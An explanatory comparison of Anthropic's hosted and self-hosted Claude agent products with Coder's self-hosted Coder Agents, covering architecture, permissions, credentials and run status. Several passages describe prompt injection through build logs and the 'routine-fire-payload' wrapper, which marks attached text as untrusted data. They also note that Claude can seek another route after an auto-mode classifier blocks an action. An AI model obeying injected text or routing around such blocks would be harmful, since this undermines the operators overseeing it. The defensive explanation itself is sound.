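# Anthropic-hosted Claude agents and Coder's self-hosted, model-agnostic Coder Agents compared (2026)

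## What is being compared, and how did the choice change during 2026?

A coding agent is software in which an AI language model works on a program's source code by itself. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and edits the code until it finishes the task or gives up. Many coding agents run on a programmer's own computer while the programmer watches. Others run on servers, where they start on a schedule or when another program signals them, and work for minutes or hours without anyone approving each step. An unattended agent needs access to a company's code and often to its internal systems, so a company that wants one has to decide whose servers it will run on.

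In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered to run agents for its customers on its own servers. That same spring, Coder, which sells software for hosting development environments in-house, released an agent that customers run themselves, using a model from any supplier. By November, Anthropic also had a version that customers could run themselves, but only in a private beta.

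### The four parts of a coding agent

A software team may have its servers compile and test the newest code every night. When this nightly build fails, an agent can start, read the error log, trace the failure to a change somebody made that afternoon, and open a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a person reviews before it goes in. This is an ordinary case, as Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing broken builds first among its examples of unattended work. This work requires a model, a harness, a sandbox and a control plane.

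The model is the neural network. It takes in text, such as the error log, and produces text, such as a request to open a file, but it cannot open the file itself. Producing this output is called inference, and for commercial models it happens in a data centre run by the model's developer or a cloud company.

The harness is ordinary software around the model. It sends the model the log and the team's instructions, and the model returns a tool call, such as "run this test again". The harness passes the call on, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, in a cycle called the agent loop. According to Coder's *Architecture*, a technical description of its agent, the loop repeats until the model responds without a tool call. The harness also manages the model's context, mostly by summarising older messages when the conversation becomes too long for the model to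 process at once.

The sandbox is the isolated container or virtual machine where the commands run. It holds a copy of the team's code, and the failing test's second run and the file changes both happen there. Coder calls it a workspace. People use Coder's workspaces too, and one created by the agent looks the same as one a programmer set up by hand.

The control plane is the central service, and it starts the agent after being notified of the failed build. It holds the settings and credentials, such as the token the agent uses to send its fix to the code host, and it keeps a record of each session (one run of the agent). Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a session as an append-only log of everything that happened, which a team would want to read if the fix looked odd.

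These four jobs don't need four separate machines. Coder runs the agent loop in its control plane, in the same program that serves the dashboard. Anthropic's engineers first put the session log, harness and sandbox together in one container. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their own private cloud then had to either connect their network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness themselves. The engineers later separated the parts, so that the harness calls the sandbox as it would any other tool. A customer could then take over one part and leave the rest where it was.

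### What "self-hosted" leaves open

Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, argues that "self-hosted" means something only once one knows which part the customer is hosting. In the case of the failed build, if the team runs the harness, the sandbox and the control plane on its own servers but uses a commercial model, the model's provider still receives the error log, the contents of every file the agent reads and the output of every command it runs, because the model cannot choose the next step without them.

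Both companies' announcements are less precise than this. In its November 12 headline, Anthropic promises agents "inside your security perimeter", but Vonk objects that, by Anthropic's own documentation, every model call leaves that perimeter. In its May 6 announcement, Coder (2026) offered agents "without sending source code, prompts, or model interactions outside their network perimeter". This is true for a customer who also hosts the model, but not for one who connects Coder Agents to Claude or GPT through the model developer's public service. Coder's documentation lists network access from the control plane to external model providers as the product's one network requirement. An air-gapped installation, which is cut off from all outside networks, needs a model hosted within it.

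### Three products of different kinds

Claude Managed Agents is a set of APIs, which let one program call another. A developer defines an agent (a model, instructions and tools), chooses where its commands will run, and starts sessions. Anthropic supplies the harness and everything else needed to run it. The result is the developer's own product, which need not be related to code. *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's launch announcement, gives examples from sales and finance at the Japanese company Rakuten. It also gives an example similar to the failed build, in which Sentry, an error-tracking software company, connected its debugging agent to a Claude agent that writes the patch and opens the pull request.

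Routines are a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's finished coding agent. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine as an automation that a user sets up once, with a prompt, a code repository and connections to other services. It then runs on a schedule, in response to a web request or after an event on GitHub. Anthropic has since renamed routines "scheduled tasks", but parts of the interface still use the old name.

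Coder Agents is a coding agent for organisations, with a chat window and an API inside a company's own installation of Coder's platform. A programmer describes a job, and the agent picks a template written by the company's platform team, creates a workspace from it and does the work there. Coder wrote the harness itself rather than wrapping Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It aims the product at banks, hospitals, government bodies and others that must keep such tools on infrastructure they control. When it announced general availability in September, Coder (2026) reported that nearly 70% of the workloads during the beta had come in through the API. This suggests that many runs were unattended, though the figure doesn't count them directly, because a person may still be waiting for the result of an API call.

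The three are not like for like, and the failed build shows how far apart they are:

- With a scheduled task, somebody writes a prompt, picks the repository and receives a web address and a token. The build server sends the failing log to that address.
- With Managed Agents, a developer has to write the program that notices the failure and opens a session.
- With Coder Agents, the build server would call the company's own Coder installation, where administrators have already connected a model and prepared the templates.

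Claude Code with its scheduled tasks is therefore the closer rival to Coder Agents, while Managed Agents is more like a toolkit a company could use to build such a rival. Anthropic makes much the same distinction, directing readers who are building their own agents rather than automating Claude Code to the scheduling feature in Managed Agents. So if Managed Agents lacks something that Coder Agents has, that may be a defect or something Anthropic expects the developer to write.

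### From April to November

The order of events in 2026 was:

- April 8: Anthropic opens Claude Managed Agents in public beta.
- April 14: Anthropic adds routines to Claude Code as a research preview.
- May 6: Coder releases Coder Agents in beta.
- May 19: Anthropic lets Managed Agents customers supply the sandbox, in public beta.
- August 6: Anthropic lets customers run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own machines, in public beta.
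- September 9: Coder makes Coder Agents generally available.
- November 12: Anthropic opens a private beta in which customers run the whole Managed Agents service, apart from the model.

On May 6 the choice was simple. Managed Agents ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, as The Decoder had reported at its launch, and so did routines. Coder could present its product as the opposite, one that ran on the customer's servers with any model. It said most other coding agents depended on "cloud-hosted orchestration", which fairly described both Anthropic services that day.

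The contrast held in that form for thirteen days. Anthropic then introduced self-hosted sandboxes at a developer conference in London (Enterprise DNA, *Anthropic Brings AI Agent Execution Into Enterprise Walls*, 2026). In the failed-build case, the code and the test run would now stay on the customer's machines or with a sandbox company such as Modal or Cloudflare, while Anthropic still ran the agent loop. The August release moved the Claude Code process, which is the harness, into the customer's network along with the files, but left the control plane and the stored transcripts with Anthropic (Anthropic, *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*). Scheduled tasks can also run in the customer's network. Until November, a team that wanted all of Managed Agents inside its own network had to build an equivalent platform itself (Pogorelec, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials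 in your environment*, 2026).

Coder, meanwhile, moved in the other direction. In the week before Coder Agents became generally available, it introduced Agent Relay, which connects agents in another company's cloud, such as Cursor's, to workspaces on the customer's infrastructure. Coder explained that enterprises draw the boundary in different places. Agent Relay divides the work roughly as Anthropic's May offering did, with Coder supplying the customer's side.

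KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) sorts the three versions of Managed Agents by who runs what, and Vonk does so in finer detail. With Claude Code and Coder Agents added from the companies' own documentation, the position in early December 2026 is this:

| Version | Model | Harness | Sandbox | Control plane, credentials and records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
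| Managed Agents, hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Beta |
| Managed Agents, self-hosted sandboxes | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer, or a sandbox company it picks | Anthropic | Beta |
| Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Claude, from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Customer | Customer | Customer | Private beta |
| Claude Code scheduled tasks, hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Research preview |
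| Claude Code, self-hosted environments | Claude, from Anthropic by default; Amazon or Google possible | Customer | Customer | Anthropic; the customer can supply its own code-host credentials | Public beta |
| Coder Agents | Any provider, or the customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Generally available |

The rows for Managed Agents describe the service as Anthropic sells it directly. Customers can also get it through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Most of the evidence behind the table comes from the vendors. Vonk relied on the announcement and the documentation and did not run the November beta, so could not measure what the server sends out in practice.

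Three of the four parts in the last row now match those in the row for fully self-hosted Managed Agents. The description "Anthropic runs the agent and Coder lets you run it" was correct in the first half of May, but by December it is correct for only some customers, depending on the version they have.

The two rows differ in which models a customer can use and where those models can run. Fully self-hosted Managed Agents lets a customer access Claude in several ways, but Pogorelec notes that Claude always runs outside the customer's network. Coder Agents also accepts models from Anthropic's competitors and models on the customer's own hardware, so it is the only entry in the table that can work in an air-gapped network.

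Coder sells its agent as a supported commercial product, but a company that wants the November version of Managed Agents has to ask its Anthropic account team for access. A company without access still has to choose between Coder Agents and an Anthropic service in which Anthropic keeps at least the control plane.

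## How does Anthropic run an agent on its own servers?

In the hosted versions of Managed Agents and Claude Code's scheduled tasks, Anthropic runs all four parts of the agent, and the customer supplies the instructions and access to the code.

### A failed build in Managed Agents

Anthropic defines an *agent* as only a saved configuration, which specifies a model, instructions and tools. It can also list connections to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. An *environment* is a second saved configuration, which specifies the network rules and installed packages for the place where the agent's commands will run. A *session* pairs an agent with an environment for one run. *Events* are the messages between the developer's program and the session. The program sends instructions, and the session sends back results, questions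 and status reports.

An agent in this sense does nothing until a session starts. The developer creates the agent and the environment once and can start any number of sessions from them. Anthropic keeps numbered versions of each agent, and a new session uses the latest version unless the developer specifies one.

For the nightly build, the developer writes a small program and has the build server notify it of each failure. The program responds with a single API call. Anthropic's *Start a session* explains that the call specifies the agent and the environment, and that the session begins work at once if the call also includes a first message, such as a request to find out why the build failed and propose a fix. According to Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the same call gives the address of the GitHub repository and a token for it, and can specify the exact commit to check out. This lets the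 agent start from the code that broke, even if the team has merged changes since.

Anthropic copies the repository into a new sandbox, and the agent loop begins. Claude reruns the failing test and may then look through that afternoon's changes. Every request and result becomes an event in the session log. The developer's program can follow the events live or fetch them all later. It can also interrupt and redirect the agent. In an example from Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the program interrupts an agent that is analysing a file and redirects it to a bug on line 42. An interrupt stops a model response immediately but can take longer to apply while a command is running.

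When the test passes, Claude commits the fix to a new branch, pushes it to GitHub, and tries to open a pull request through GitHub's MCP server. An unattended run may stop at this last step. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Permission policies*, built-in tools run without confirmation, but tools from an MCP server need approval. Claude can therefore run any shell command in the sandbox, including the one that pushes the branch, but the session pauses before the pull request is opened and waits indefinitely for approval.

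The developer can get around this by marking GitHub's tools as always allowed, or by having the program answer the request for approval. The developer can also use a policy called "auto", under which Anthropic's server evaluates each call. The server runs the call if it is rated safe, denies it if the risk appears high, and pauses for approval if the evaluation is inconclusive. The developer's program cannot override a denial.

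The server's judgement depends partly on what the developer has asked for. It treats everything the program posts as a user message as the developer's intent, but not tool results or fetched web pages. If a program pastes the raw error log into its first message, every line is therefore treated as a request from the developer, including any line that an outsider managed to get printed there. Anthropic warns of this where a program relays messages from untrusted users, and the same reasoning applies to logs. It should be safer to put the log in a file and tell the agent to read it, because the contents then arrive as a tool result.

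A session goes idle when Claude has nothing more to do. Anthropic then saves the state of the sandbox, including files and installed packages, so that a later message can resume the work. A session also goes idle when it is waiting for an approval or has reached a spending cap that the developer set at the start, so an idle session has not necessarily finished its task. The idle event includes a reason that distinguishes these cases, but an interrupted turn has the same reason as one that ended by itself. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session can also be idle while a larger workflow is still open.

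### Why Anthropic separated the harness, the sandbox and the log

Anthropic's original single-container design was simple. File edits went directly to a local disk, and the engineers had no connections between services to design. But if the container failed, the session was lost. System administrators call this kind of server a "pet", because staff have to nurse it and can't risk losing it.

An unresponsive container was hard to fix, according to Anthropic's engineers, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell which had happened, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, but containers often held customers' data, so engineers essentially couldn't debug them. The arrangement also put credentials at risk because code that Claude had written ran alongside them. A prompt injection, which is text planted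 in something the agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions, only had to get Claude to read its own environment.

In the design that replaced it, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, and the session log is kept outside both. The benefit is clearest when something crashes partway through the failed-build job.

If the sandbox crashes while the tests are running, the harness gets an error and passes it to Claude like any other failed tool call. Claude can ask to try again, which starts a new container from a standard recipe. Anthropic describes saving a sandbox's full state when a session goes idle, not continuously, so Claude would probably have to repeat any edits made since the last save that it had not pushed.

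A harness failure does less damage because the harness writes each step to the session log as it goes. A new harness can start, read the log and carry on from the last event without needing anything from the old one. While Anthropic retries after a temporary fault, the session shows the status "rescheduling", and the developer's program doesn't have to start the job again. The log is now the one part that Anthropic must not lose, since both the new harness and anyone investigating the run depend on it.

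The log also helps with long jobs. Summarising or deleting old messages to save space means guessing what the agent won't need later. A compiler warning that looked irrelevant in the first hour may explain a later failure. The log keeps the full record, so the harness can retrieve original events, such as the few just before a particular command, even after dropping them from the model's context.

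Anthropic also kept the harness replaceable because harnesses go out of date. Its engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared its context limit, so they made the harness clear the context at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, and clearing the context had become "dead weight". Under Managed Agents, Anthropic updates the harness itself, and customers get the changes without doing anything. But this also means the harness can change while a customer's working product depends on it. A developer can hold an agent at a fixed version, but that version covers only the agent's own configuration and doesn't include the harness.

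The separation also made sessions start faster. In the old design, every session had to wait for a container, a copy of the repository and a running process before Claude produced anything, even if the job never needed a sandbox. With the harness outside the container, Claude could begin as soon as the harness had read the log. Anthropic reports that the median time to first token, the wait between accepting a job and producing the first piece of a response, fell by roughly 60%. The 95th-percentile time, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

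These percentages come from Anthropic's own measurements against its earlier design. Anthropic didn't publish the times in seconds, so the percentages can't show whether Managed Agents starts faster than Coder Agents. They also matter more for a chat product than for a nightly build, where no user is waiting for the first word and an agent that has to rerun a test needs its sandbox almost immediately anyway.

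In April, Anthropic started a container only when Claude asked for one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June, describes Claude reasoning while the environment starts. According to the current documentation, the sandbox starts to load as soon as the session exists, so that the first command doesn't have to wait for it.

### Schedules and stored credentials

In June, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced "scheduled deployments", a built-in scheduler that can run a Managed Agents job every night, for example. Developers previously had to supply their own scheduler. Actively AI, which makes sales software, used the feature to replace its own scheduling infrastructure, and Rakuten's staff use it to produce weekly and monthly reports from spreadsheets.

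A scheduled deployment combines an agent, an environment, a first message and a timetable in cron format, the Unix notation for recurring jobs. Anthropic starts a new session each time the deployment is due. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* specifies one-minute granularity for timetables and a limit of 1,000 deployments per organisation. To spread the load, Anthropic delays each start by a varying amount, up to nine minutes for a nightly job.

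If a scheduled run fails to start, the agent usually doesn't run until the next scheduled time. For example, if Anthropic's rate limits block the new session, the service records the failure and doesn't retry. It also doesn't make up runs missed while a deployment was paused. Some faults, such as an archived environment, pause the whole deployment. A team relying on a nightly job would therefore want to receive the notifications Anthropic sends for these events. For the failed build, a call from the build server works better than a schedule. The call starts the agent within moments of the failure, and only when there is something to fix, whereas a scheduled agent might check for failures only once each morning.

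A vault stores credentials for outside services, such as keys and tokens, usually for one end user, and a session refers to the vault by its ID. The failed-build agent needs a vault for its pull request because its configuration contains the address of GitHub's MCP server but no token. Vaults already supported MCP tokens before June, when Anthropic added support for environment variables, the named values from which command-line programs read their keys.

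Suppose the agent has to look up the failure in Sentry, the error tracker, using Sentry's command-line program. The developer stores the Sentry key in a vault and lists the hosts that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the program has only a placeholder for the key, which it includes in its request. Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves the sandbox, but only if the request is going to a listed host. Any other host receives the placeholder. If the developer changes the key in the vault, sessions already in progress pick up the new one.

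This swap works only for programs that send the key exactly as they find it. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a program that checks its key's format at startup may reject the placeholder, and one that uses the key to compute a signature, as Amazon's cloud requires, will produce an invalid signature. The swap also applies only to outgoing requests, so if a service returns a new token in exchange for the key, that token is visible in the sandbox.

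### Three ways to start a scheduled task

With Claude Code's scheduled tasks, Anthropic has already written the program around the agent. Besides the prompt, the repositories and the connections to other services (MCP connections, which Anthropic calls connectors), the user only has to choose a model, an environment and a trigger. The new name is slightly misleading, since a scheduled task doesn't need a schedule. A single task can combine all three triggers, and Anthropic's current documentation sets rules for each:

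- **A schedule.** The task runs at set times or once at a chosen moment. Anthropic rejects timetables that would run it more than once an hour. A run set for exactly nine o'clock may start several minutes late, so Anthropic suggests choosing a time a few minutes past the hour.
- **A web request.** Any system that sends the task's token to its web address starts a run, and it gets back a link to the session. The token works for that task and nothing else.
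- **A GitHub event.** The task runs when something happens in a repository, such as the opening of a pull request. Filters can narrow this down, for example to pull requests that are no longer drafts.

The web request suits the failed build best, even for a team that builds its software on GitHub, because Anthropic's early documentation was inconsistent about which GitHub events could start a task. One early version included the completion of an automated GitHub workflow, while Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* listed only pull requests and releases. Anthropic warns that the feature's behaviour may change during the preview.

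The limits have also changed. At launch, an account could start 5 runs a day on the Pro plan, 15 on Max and 25 on Team or Enterprise, according to *Claude Code Routines*, a summary of Anthropic's launch post. The current documentation instead lists an hourly limit for each way of starting a run, and runs also count towards the account's ordinary subscription usage. Anthropic drops GitHub events above the hourly cap rather than queuing them, so a task that reviews every pull request may miss some at busy times.

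However a run is triggered, it normally begins with a new session and a fresh copy of the repository, though a task inside a Claude Code "project" can continue an existing conversation. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, written in the summer, describes a new virtual machine for each session, with common programming tools already installed. The agent sees whatever the team has committed to the repository, including instructions for Claude, but not the settings on a programmer's own laptop. A setup script can install anything else the build needs, and Anthropic saves the result so the script doesn't have to run every time.

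Because each run starts fresh, one night's half-finished work can't interfere with the next night's run. However, the agent has no record of trying the same fix yesterday unless the earlier run left a trace somewhere it will look, such as a pull request or a ticket. Each GitHub event also starts its own session, so two updates to one pull request in quick succession produce two agents working independently.

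Claude starts from the repository's default branch unless the prompt names another, and it pushes its changes to a new branch whose name begins with claude/. At launch, Claude could push only to branches with this prefix until the user lifted the limit for a repository. According to the current documentation, the prefix is a default that the prompt can change, and Anthropic refers teams that want a firm limit to GitHub's branch protection rules. Those rules apply to the GitHub access of the person who set up the task, so a rule that this person can bypass won't stop Claude.

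After the push, Claude can open a draft pull request, as it does in Anthropic's example of a task that responds to alerts. With the optional auto-fix feature, Claude also watches a pull request, investigates failed checks and reviewers' comments, and pushes another fix if one is clear. Its replies appear under the user's name, labeled as written by Claude Code. Anthropic advises caution in repositories where comments can trigger other automation, because a reply from Claude could start a deployment.

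A task can also stop running without anyone noticing. If the user's GitHub connection expires, Anthropic skips scheduled runs and turns the task off after 72 hours. The task stays off until someone reconnects GitHub and turns it back on.

### How Claude treats text sent with a request

Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* states that the build server can send at most 65,536 characters of text with its request. A long build log won't fit, so the server would have to send only the part around the error. Anthropic doesn't parse the text, and Claude receives it exactly as sent.

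Anthropic wraps this text in a block named "routine-fire-payload", labels the contents as untrusted data, and tells Claude not to follow any instructions inside unless the task's saved prompt says to. The saved prompt therefore has to mention the block. If it says only "keep our nightly build working", Claude treats the attached log as background and may do nothing with it. A prompt that works would tell Claude to investigate the build failure described in the "routine-fire-payload" block.

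At launch, Anthropic appended the text to the prompt as a user message, and it added the wrapper later. Anthropic says it did this in case a token leaks. Anyone with the token can still start the task, but their text now reaches Claude marked as data rather than as instructions. The wrapper should also help when the token is safe but the log contains untrusted text, such as a sentence addressed to the agent and printed by an outside contributor's code. However, the wrapper only labels the text, so Claude could still follow instructions in it.

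Other companies have built on this division. Luciq's *anthropic routine* describes how the company's monitoring service sends only structured data about bugs and crashes to a customer's task. The customer writes the agent's instructions for handling that data in the saved prompt.

Claude accepts the saved prompt as its assignment because an authorised user stored it in advance, but the prompt doesn't count as live input from that user. If an action needs someone's consent during the run, the prompt can't serve as that consent.

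### When a run stops for a person

A new run on Anthropic's servers now normally starts in auto mode, in which a classifier model allows or blocks each action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. A single block doesn't end the run, and Claude can look for another way to do the job. If the blocks reach a set threshold, a prompt appears in the session and stays there until someone answers it. This is a change from Anthropic's early documentation, in which the company promised "no approval prompts during a run".

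A run also stops when it meets an "ask" rule, which, according to Anthropic, requires confirmation every time Claude Code tries to use a particular tool, even in auto mode. A team may have written such a rule for programmers who are at their screens to give that confirmation. If the cloud session also reads the settings that contain the rule, the nightly run will stop too, so reviewing these rules before relying on an overnight task is worthwhile.

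An organisation can turn off auto mode, and some models don't support it. When auto mode is unavailable, a run keeps the permission mode it started with.

The user answers a waiting prompt by opening the run from the task's page. Anthropic shuts down a cloud session and reclaims its virtual machine after a period of inactivity, which includes time spent waiting for approval to use a connector. Reopening the session restores the conversation on a new machine, but not shell commands that were still running. A Managed Agents session, by contrast, normally waits for approval without a time limit.

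### What "Succeeded" means

Each task has a page that lists its past runs as succeeded, failed or cancelled. The status describes how the session ended, not whether Claude did the work. A run counts as succeeded if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Archiving the session later changes the run's status to cancelled.

By default, a task's environment can reach public package registries and common development sites, but not a company's internal servers. If the test suite for the failed build needs a library from an internal server, the download fails and Claude can't run the tests. Claude may explain this clearly in its last message and stop, but the history will still show the run as succeeded, because Anthropic records blocked requests, missing tools and unfinished work only in the session's transcript. A user can read the transcript or ask Claude Code why last night's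 run did nothing, and Claude will read the log and explain.

The record of a scheduled deployment in Managed Agents shows even less, because success there means only that a session started. Developers can, however, define the desired outcome in a rubric, and the agent grades its own work against it. With either product, a more direct way to check a fix for a broken build is to have the build server test the agent's branch and count the run as successful only if the tests pass.

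## How does Coder Agents run a task on the customer's servers?

Coder Agents fixes a failed build in much the same cycle as Claude does on Anthropic's servers, but the customer's staff set up and run the system. They must first connect a model and write at least one template that Coder can use to create workspaces.

### From the failed build to a pull request

When the nightly build fails, the build server sends one web request to the company's Coder installation. The example request in Coder's *Migrate from the Tasks API to the Chats API* contains a token, a prompt ("Fix the failing tests in the auth service") and the ID of an organisation, which is a division of the installation with its own members and models. Teams that use GitHub can add a ready-made GitHub Action instead of writing the request. Coder calls each session a chat, even if a build server started it.

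The chat belongs to the owner of the token, and the build server can't assign it to anyone else. The agent has that user's permissions and acts under that user's name, so if the team uses a programmer's token, the programmer will appear to have opened the agent's pull requests. The team can create a service account for the job, but Coder's *Getting started* warns that service accounts, unlike ordinary members, don't get access to Coder Agents by default, so an administrator has to grant it.

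The control plane saves the prompt in its database and sends it to the model. To fix a build, the agent has to read code and run tests, so it looks through the templates available to the user, picks one and creates a workspace. The model could answer a general question about caching without a workspace.

Every workspace runs a small background program that also serves programmers' editors and terminals. The program opens an outgoing connection to the control plane, which sends the agent's tool calls back through the same connection. Coder points out that the workspace therefore needs no open inbound ports, and the agent needs no network route that programmers weren't already using. When the model issues a command to rerun the failing test, the control plane sends it over this connection, and the background program runs it and returns the output. The agent can then edit the faulty file, rerun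 the test, commit the fix and push a branch.

Coder's built-in tools cover files, shell commands and workspaces, but none opens a pull request, so the agent has to use a command-line program or an MCP server for that. Coder's example prompt has the agent use gh, GitHub's command-line program, so the template has to include gh and a way to log in.

Coder describes the control plane as carrying out the model's tool calls without an approval step, so the run shouldn't stop to ask permission before the pull request, whereas a Managed Agents session does so by default. The main exception is plan mode. In this mode the agent can investigate and run commands but can write only a plan, and it then waits for the user to select "Implement plan". A team would leave plan mode off for overnight work.

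When the model responds without a tool call, the loop ends and the chat's status becomes "waiting". A chat also has this status if somebody interrupted it or if it hasn't yet received its first message. There is a separate "error" status, but as with Anthropic's products, the team has to test the branch to find out whether the fix works.

An agent can also get stuck repeating the same steps. By default, Coder stops a turn after 1,200 model responses, according to Coder's *Platform controls*, so an agent stuck on one broken test can continue for a long time. An administrator can lower the limit, but only for the whole installation.

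Like Anthropic, Coder stores the history of a run outside the sandbox. If someone deletes the workspace halfway through the job, the chat survives, and the agent can create another workspace and continue from the last branch it pushed. It would have to redo any edits it hadn't pushed. With Coder Agents, though, the customer's database administrators are responsible for keeping the history safe.

### How the agent chooses a workspace

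Platform teams write Coder's templates in Terraform, a language for describing servers and other infrastructure in text files. A template for the failed build might specify a Linux container with the right version of Python, a test database, and rules about which hosts the container can reach.

The agent chooses a template by its name, its description of up to 128 characters, and an excerpt from its README, without reading the Terraform. One of Coder's examples of a good description begins "Python backend services for the payments repo", while a description like "Team A template v2" doesn't help the model choose. If the description is vague, the agent could pick a workspace that lacks the tools for the job, and nobody would be there to correct it at night.

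For recurring jobs, Coder recommends not leaving this choice to the model. The build server first creates a workspace from a specified template, then starts the chat with that workspace's ID. This adds one API call to the nightly job, and the agent gets the same kind of environment every time.

Creating the workspace is the main delay when a task starts. If it takes more than a minute, Coder suggests keeping a pool of prebuilt workspaces running so that the agent can take one immediately. Without Coder's AI Premium licence, an installation runs at most five agents at once and queues the rest, so if one bad change breaks eight builds, three of the agents will start late.

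The sources are less clear about when the workspace stops. In a July overview of its products, Coder (2026) wrote that workspaces are "torn down when the task is done". The current documentation instead describes a timer that the template can set, and a fallback that an administrator can set for templates without one. The agent can also stop its workspace with a tool, but if it doesn't and nobody has set a timer, the workspace may keep running after the build is fixed. Interrupting the agent doesn't necessarily stop the workspace either.

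### Connecting a model

An administrator first adds a provider to the Coder dashboard by entering its type, its credentials and the web address for requests. The administrator then adds a model from that provider, entering the provider's exact name for it and the amount of text it can process at once. Coder's *Models* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's Bedrock service among the supported provider types. Another type, "OpenAI Compatible", works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and a company uses it to connect a model running on its own hardware.

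Coder can fail to detect errors in some of these settings. It checks that the address is a properly formed URL, but a properly formed URL may not lead to a working model service. It also uses the administrator's figure for the context limit to decide when to summarise older messages. If that figure is higher than the model can handle, the summary would presumably come too late, and a long run could fail partway through. A company that hosts its own model would have to get the figure from whoever configured the model server.

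The "any model" claim also has exceptions. For example, Coder Agents can't use GitHub Copilot, because Copilot accepts only tokens that an official Copilot program has created.

Coder Agents sends its requests through AI Gateway, Coder's proxy for model services, and the provider's keys never enter the workspace. Users choose from the models administrators have enabled and can switch models when they continue a chat. The build server can specify a model in its request or use the organisation's default.

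Administrators can also assign models to particular tasks, such as summarising old messages or running the sub-agents that only read code. If someone later disables one of these models, Coder usually falls back to another, such as the one the chat is using. The nightly job can then continue, but part of it may run on a different model from the one the team tested.

### Prompts, skills, tools and sub-agents

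Administrators can write a system prompt, text that the model receives at the start of every chat. It might specify how to name branches or format commit messages. Each organisation can add its own instructions after this prompt. Coder copies both texts into a chat when the chat begins, so a change applies only to new chats. A nightly job that opens a new chat each time will use the updated text, but a long-running chat keeps the old instructions.

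Even the current rules are only instructions to a model, and Coder acknowledges that "there is no guarantee the agent will comply every time". It says it intends to enforce important limits, such as where an agent may push code, through the network and infrastructure.

A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work. The model starts with only the skill's name and description, and loads the instructions when it needs them. The team could write a skill for nightly builds that lists the unreliable tests and explains how to read the log. Coder's *Extending agents* describes skills that belong to a user, an organisation or a project, as well as skills stored as files in the workspace. Only a workspace skill can include extra files, such as a script for sorting the test results. The team can put instructions that apply to every chat using a workspace in a file called AGENTS.md.

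Coder Agents can get additional tools from MCP servers in two ways. Administrators can register external servers for an organisation, with a list of the tools the agent may use. Template authors can list servers in a file inside the workspace. Connections to those servers run from the workspace and work only while it is running.

The workspace doesn't report any of its skills or MCP tools until its startup scripts finish, so an agent that begins immediately may have only files and shell commands to work with. For the failed build, a script could create the workspace in advance and wait for startup to finish before opening the chat.

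The main agent can also pass work to sub-agents, each with its own context. One could read the afternoon's changes while another looks for earlier failures of the same test, and neither would fill the main agent's context with unneeded text. Sub-agents can't create workspaces or start other sub-agents.

### Claude Code or Codex inside a workspace

Coder's customers can install Claude Code, Codex or another agent in a workspace instead of using Coder's own agent. It works much as it would on a programmer's laptop, with the harness running beside the code rather than in the control plane. The workspace then needs network access to the model service, or to a proxy such as AI Gateway, and a credential for it.

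Coder recommends this arrangement for teams that already have a preferred agent and a programmer managing each session. For unsupervised work, it recommends Coder Agents, in which the control plane manages the session. That advice favours Coder's own product, but somebody does have to start a third-party agent in its workspace, keep it running and collect its results.

A team that switches from Claude Code to Coder Agents can keep using Claude, but it has to use Coder's harness instead of Anthropic's, which could affect the quality of the work. Anthropic's engineers had to change their harness when a new Claude model behaved differently from the last one, and Coder has to make one harness suit models from many companies. Coder argues that the differences between harnesses are shrinking, but its beta and general-availability announcements include no success rates that would test this.

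Coder used to sell Coder Tasks, which ran third-party agents unattended. It started an agent such as Claude Code inside a workspace and controlled it through AgentAPI, a program that gave different command-line agents a common interface. Tasks kept both the model's key and the conversation in the workspace. Its templates needed special Terraform code, whereas Coder Agents can use any template with a clear description.

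In Coder's *Introducing Agent Relay* (2026), Seth Shelnutt, the company's vice president of engineering, explained that Coder changed its approach because AgentAPI never caught on as a standard and command-line agents were awkward to recreate in a web application.

In its May 6 post on the beta, Coder (2026) said that Coder Agents would replace Tasks over time. On September 1, it disabled Tasks in version 2.37. According to Coder's *Tasks Migration Guide*, Premium customers can use an older release with 12 months of extended support, counted from June 2. In current versions, requests to the Tasks API fail, so customers have to rewrite their integrations for chats, which use different requests and status names.

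### Agent Relay

Coder's Agent Relay connects cloud-hosted agents to Coder workspaces. It began on September 2 as a private preview with the coding tool Cursor. Coder's current documentation, *Agent Relay*, lists it as a beta that also supports Claude Code.

A developer starts a session in Cursor as usual and selects a pool of machines that the company has registered. Agent Relay, a small program on the company's side, picks up the request and finds the Coder user with the same email address. It then has Coder build a workspace for that user from the pool's template. A Cursor program inside the workspace connects to the session and carries out the agent's tool calls. When the session ends, Agent Relay deletes the workspace.

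Cursor still runs the agent loop and the model in its cloud. Coder's press release (2026) is therefore misleading where the company promises that customers can run Cursor's agents "entirely on their own infrastructure". According to the documentation, Agent Relay can't make a session air-gapped because the workspace must reach the provider's service.

Coder's announcement gives the example of a bank whose firewall lets the workspace reach only the bank's Git server and artifact registry. The session wouldn't work under those rules because, according to Coder's *Agent Relay for Cursor*, a workspace must also reach several Cursor addresses and a Cursor storage area on Amazon's cloud.

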